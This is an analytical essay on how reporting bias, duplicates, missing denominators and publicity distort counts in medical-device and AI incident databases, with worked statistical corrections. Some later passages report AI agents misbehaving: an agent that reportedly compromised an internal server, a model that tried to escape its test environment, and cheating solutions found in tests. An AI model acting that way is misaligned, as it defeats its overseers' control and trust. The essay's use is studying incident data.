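US manufacturers generally have 30 days to report an event. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of about 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's figure of more than 1.2 million late reports includes those without valid dates, and only about 600,000 were demonstrably late.

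Those 600,000 include 14% of all malfunction reports, 13% of injury reports and 7% of death reports. Three manufacturers account for more than half of them. A count for the most recent year is therefore incomplete, and one company clearing its backlog can make failures appear to rise suddenly.

The codes can also hide deaths. AHRQ PSNet's *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration medical device adverse event reports* describes a study that used software to read the reports' text and found that about 17% of the events in which a patient died had a code other than "death". *Evaluating the impact* cites a higher figure, nearly a quarter. The error can also go the other way, as in the two death reports on the DarioHealth monitor. Anyone comparing how deadly the classes are should read the reports instead of relying on the outcome code.

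Duplicate reports inflate the count of some events. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents*, a study of devices that treat patients with heat and other forms of energy, warns that several linked records in MAUDE can describe one event. An engineering manager told Mishali and colleagues about receiving up to ten identical emails about one issue in a day. Events that involve many people are the most likely to generate duplicates, while a confusing screen that only one user noticed will produce at most one report.

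Publicity can bring in reports of old events as well as new ones. Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, found 4,994 reports from the first ten months of 2018 about Essure, a contraceptive implant on the market since 2002. By 2018 the implant had attracted lawsuits and heavy press coverage. We can't tell from the count alone how many reports described new injuries and how many came from women who had only just learned they could report. Publicity also tends to influence what people blame, so a story about a dangerous product will probably attract more reports of system failure than of use error.

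Even a complete set of reports would lack a denominator, the number of times people used the product. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, about devices that treat irregular heart rhythms, explains that MAUDE doesn't record how many procedures took place. So if 30% of a catheter's reports mention a stroke, we can't conclude that 30% of patients had one, or that the catheter is riskier than one where 10% of reports do.

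### What differential reporting does to the shares

Suppose 100 incidents of each class happen, and people report 40% of the system failures, 10% of the use errors and 5% of the interaction failures. These rates are invented, but their order fits the evidence above.

| Class | True incidents | Reporting rate | Reports | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 100 | 40% | 40 | 73% |
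| Use error | 100 | 10% | 10 | 18% |
| Interaction failure | 100 | 5% | 5 | 9% |

A reader of this database would think that system failures were eight times as common as interaction failures, although the two are equally common. If a news story about confusing AI interfaces then doubled the reporting rate for interaction failures, their share of the database would rise from 9% to 17% even though they occurred no more often.

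The correction is simple if the rates are known. The analyst divides each count by its reporting rate, so five reports at a rate of 5% become 100 incidents. But a small error in a low rate has a large effect. This is what happens to the same five reports if the analyst assumes a different rate and leaves the other two classes alone:

| Assumed rate for interaction failures | Estimated incidents | Share of all incidents |
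|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 20% |
| 5% | 100 | 33% |
| 2.5% | 200 | 50% |

Nobody has measured these rates for AI incidents, so an analyst who corrects a count should publish a range of results and the assumption behind each.

### Recalculating the risk from use errors

The same reasoning applies to the finding that use problems with machine-learning devices were 4.2 times as likely to harm patients as device problems (10 of 18 use problems against 33 of 248 device problems). This ratio is accurate for the reports, but it matches the actual risk only if people are equally likely to report harmless cases of both kinds. They probably aren't, because the US rule on near misses covers only malfunctions.

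Suppose people report harmless use errors a quarter as often as everything else. The eight harmless use problems in the data would then represent 32, for a total of 42:

(10 ÷ 42) ÷ (33 ÷ 248) = 0.238 ÷ 0.133 ≈ 1.8

With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 3.9, which includes 1, the value that means no difference. If people reported harmless use errors only an eighth as often, the estimate would fall to about 1.

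Other assumptions raise the figure:

| Assumption | Use problems with harm | Device problems with harm | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reporting | 10 of 18 | 33 of 248 | 4.2 |
| Harmless use errors reported a quarter as often | 10 of 42 | 33 of 248 | 1.8 |
| All harmless problems reported a quarter as often | 10 of 42 | 33 of 893 | 6.4 |
| Harmful use errors reported half as often | 20 of 28 | 33 of 248 | 5.4 |

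The last assumption is plausible too. An Israeli ministry official told Mishali and colleagues that hospitals become more guarded if they fear legal action, and the GAO found that hospitals were less likely to report problems that had injured someone. The case for a quarter is somewhat better because it follows from the reporting rules, but neither number comes from a measurement. Use errors may well be more dangerous, but these reports can't establish by how much.

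### What news-based databases miss

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC depend mostly on journalists, who have little reason to cover a clerk's typing error. They are more likely to write about a famous company, a criminal or an agent that appears to have gone rogue. The AIID lists 12 reports about the breach at Hugging Face, but only one about an OpenAI research agent that reportedly compromised an internal chip-design server. Both collections publish mainly in English, so they are probably less likely to include an incident that only Indonesian newspapers covered.

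The AI Incident Database (AIID) also requires a new incident to have a report published elsewhere. It exempts "variants", which it defines as cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known incident, but groups them under the first incident. The AIID therefore excludes a new kind of interaction failure that only its victim knows about, and it may count a fault that affects a thousand people as one incident. MAUDE can hold several records for one event, so totals from the two databases measure different things.

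*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society, though companies and governments could fill some of the gaps. These contributors rarely have access to an agent's written reasoning or browser history, the kind of evidence that Ezell and colleagues say public sources leave out. The databases therefore miss some incidents and lack the evidence to classify others.

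The overlap between the two collections gives a rough idea of how many incidents both miss. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title and found that only six appeared in both. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. They mark the fish in the first catch, release them and see how many turn up in the second. The fewer marked fish they catch again, the larger the population must be:

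20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53

Together, the two databases contain 30 different incidents, so on this estimate they miss another 23. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only six matches. Four matches would have given a total of 80 incidents, and eight would have given 40.

The estimate is probably too low because the method assumes that the two databases collect incidents independently. Both draw on the same news, and a story big enough for one is likely to reach the other. This makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, which lowers the estimated total. An incident that no journalist heard about cannot appear in either database, so the 53 is an estimate of publicly reported incidents only. The comparison may also have missed matches where the AIID described an incident without using "agent" in the title, which would make the estimate too high.

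That last problem can be serious. Wang and colleagues' full search found 979 candidate records in the two databases, and only 29 were duplicates. The same formula gives more than 7,000 candidates when applied to those records. Some of this difference probably comes from records of the same event that the search or the comparison failed to match. Capture-recapture can show that coverage is incomplete, but nobody should quote its result as the number of AI incidents.

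The study's check on its own search is more reliable. Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 records that their search had not retrieved, and found 23 relevant incidents:

23 ÷ 280 × 2,775 ≈ 228

The 95% confidence interval is roughly 150 to 330. Together with the 695 incidents in the study, this suggests that the search found about three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, so the list of modes seems fairly complete. Each mode's share of incidents could still be wrong if the search found some modes more reliably than others, for instance because it looked for well-known products.

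### Public counts and the companies' own

In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. A few days earlier, OpenAI had spoken of "dozens", as Marcus (2026) pointed out in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has only 44 entries in its public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

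These numbers count different things:

| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC and AIID, June 2026 | 3,754 | Publicly reported incidents involving any kind of AI, before removing duplicates |
| METR | 44 | Cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, with enough detail to describe |
| Mills | Tens of thousands | Steps by advanced models that outside evaluators would consider problematic |

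The count Mills reports includes internal tests as well as real use, and failed attempts as well as successful ones. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the cases had caused no known harm, so many would not be AI incidents under the definitions in the public databases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* distinguishes between a harm event, a near miss and a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to either. An agent that tries and fails to leave a sealed test environment may have revealed only a hazard.

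The AIID and OpenAI may also count incidents differently. The AIID has one entry for the Hugging Face breach, which involved hundreds of agents. If OpenAI counts each agent's run separately, its records could contain hundreds of entries for the same breach.

Mills's unnamed sources also say that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, which gives a rough denominator. For example, 20,000 incidents in 400,000 runs would be a rate of 5%. The real rate is unknown, because some incidents happened outside testing and the two figures may cover different periods. Anthropic has published a proper rate for one behavior, trying to escape the test environment. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way. That is weak evidence of how often it would try in ordinary use.

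The internal count still matters because it shows that companies know of far more bad behavior than the public does, and Mills reports that many of the cases have yet to become public. But it can't be added to the public totals to find the most common class. The companies were looking for misbehavior by models, so their list will contain very few use errors or confusing screens. Adding 20,000 such cases to Wang and colleagues' 695 would make nearly every AI incident look like a system failure.

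METR's catalogue shows how disclosure affects comparisons between companies. METR found 24 of its 44 incidents in public documents, with 21 coming from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's agents may be no worse than anyone else's, since a company that published nothing would have no entries from this source. METR also chose the 18 most interesting incidents from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. It says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

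### Which comparisons the counts allow

One well-documented case shows that a kind of failure can happen. Counts of incident reports can show a change over time in one product if the reporting rules, amount of use and level of publicity have stayed about the same. They rarely show which class of incident is most common or which product is safest.

Some differences are so large that even substantial reporting bias would not explain them. An analyst can check this by calculating how unequal reporting would have to be to produce the result. For device problems and use problems in the 2023 analysis to be equally common in reality, people would have to report use problems about one-fourteenth as often as device problems. A deputy hospital director told Mishali and colleagues that human error causes 80% of events with medical devices in general. If that held for these devices, people would have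 to report use problems about one fifty-fifth as often, which is hard to believe. But if the mammography machine that dominates the reports is excluded, a fourfold difference in reporting would be enough for the two kinds of problem to be equally common, which is quite possible.

### Better data

Exposure data, meaning records of how much people use each product, would allow incident counts to be converted into rates. Suppose one invoice-paying assistant has 40 reported incidents in ten million payments and a rival has ten in one million. The first has more reported incidents, but its rate is 4 per million payments, compared with 10 for the rival. Vendors already have usage records, since they usually charge by use. Exposure data don't account for unreported incidents, however, so the comparison still assumes that both products' customers are equally likely to report an incident.

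Sampled logs can reveal incidents that nobody reported, though reviewers also need a record of what the screen showed. If a vendor reviews a random 2,000 of its million payments and finds six interaction failures, the estimate for all the payments is 3,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,100 to 6,500. If customers had reported only 30 such failures, the reporting rate for this class would be about 1%, which is the figure the corrections above lack. But sampling is poor at finding rare disasters. An event that happens once in a million payments has a 0.2% chance of being in the sample, so a vendor still needs people to report what they see.

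The GAO recommended something similar in 1986, a voluntary system in which a representative sample of hospitals would report device problems. The health department replied that hospitals had been reluctant to take part in an earlier attempt and that funding had been short. The GAO thought hospitals had become more willing and that the new system might cost little more than the existing one. AI vendors have an advantage because they can sample records they already hold, but customers would need to know that someone might read their data.

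Confidential reporting addresses the fear of blame. The body that receives a report knows who sent it but keeps the name private. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* points out that learning from incidents and punishing those responsible usually call for separate systems, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. The US Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. Confidential reports are more useful than anonymous ones for classifying causes, because an investigator can ask the person who sent the report what they saw on the screen.

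One study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the aviation agency's systems. AI incidents are unlikely to be reported at that rate, since a bird strike often leaves physical evidence and is rarely anybody's fault. But some companies are willing to share cases privately. Two of the incidents in METR's catalogue came from companies that asked not to be named.

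Confidential reporting can introduce its own bias. US pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can avoid some penalties, which gives them a particular reason to report their own mistakes. A similar scheme for AI would probably increase the share of use errors in the database, and analysts would have to allow for that before concluding that users had become more careless.
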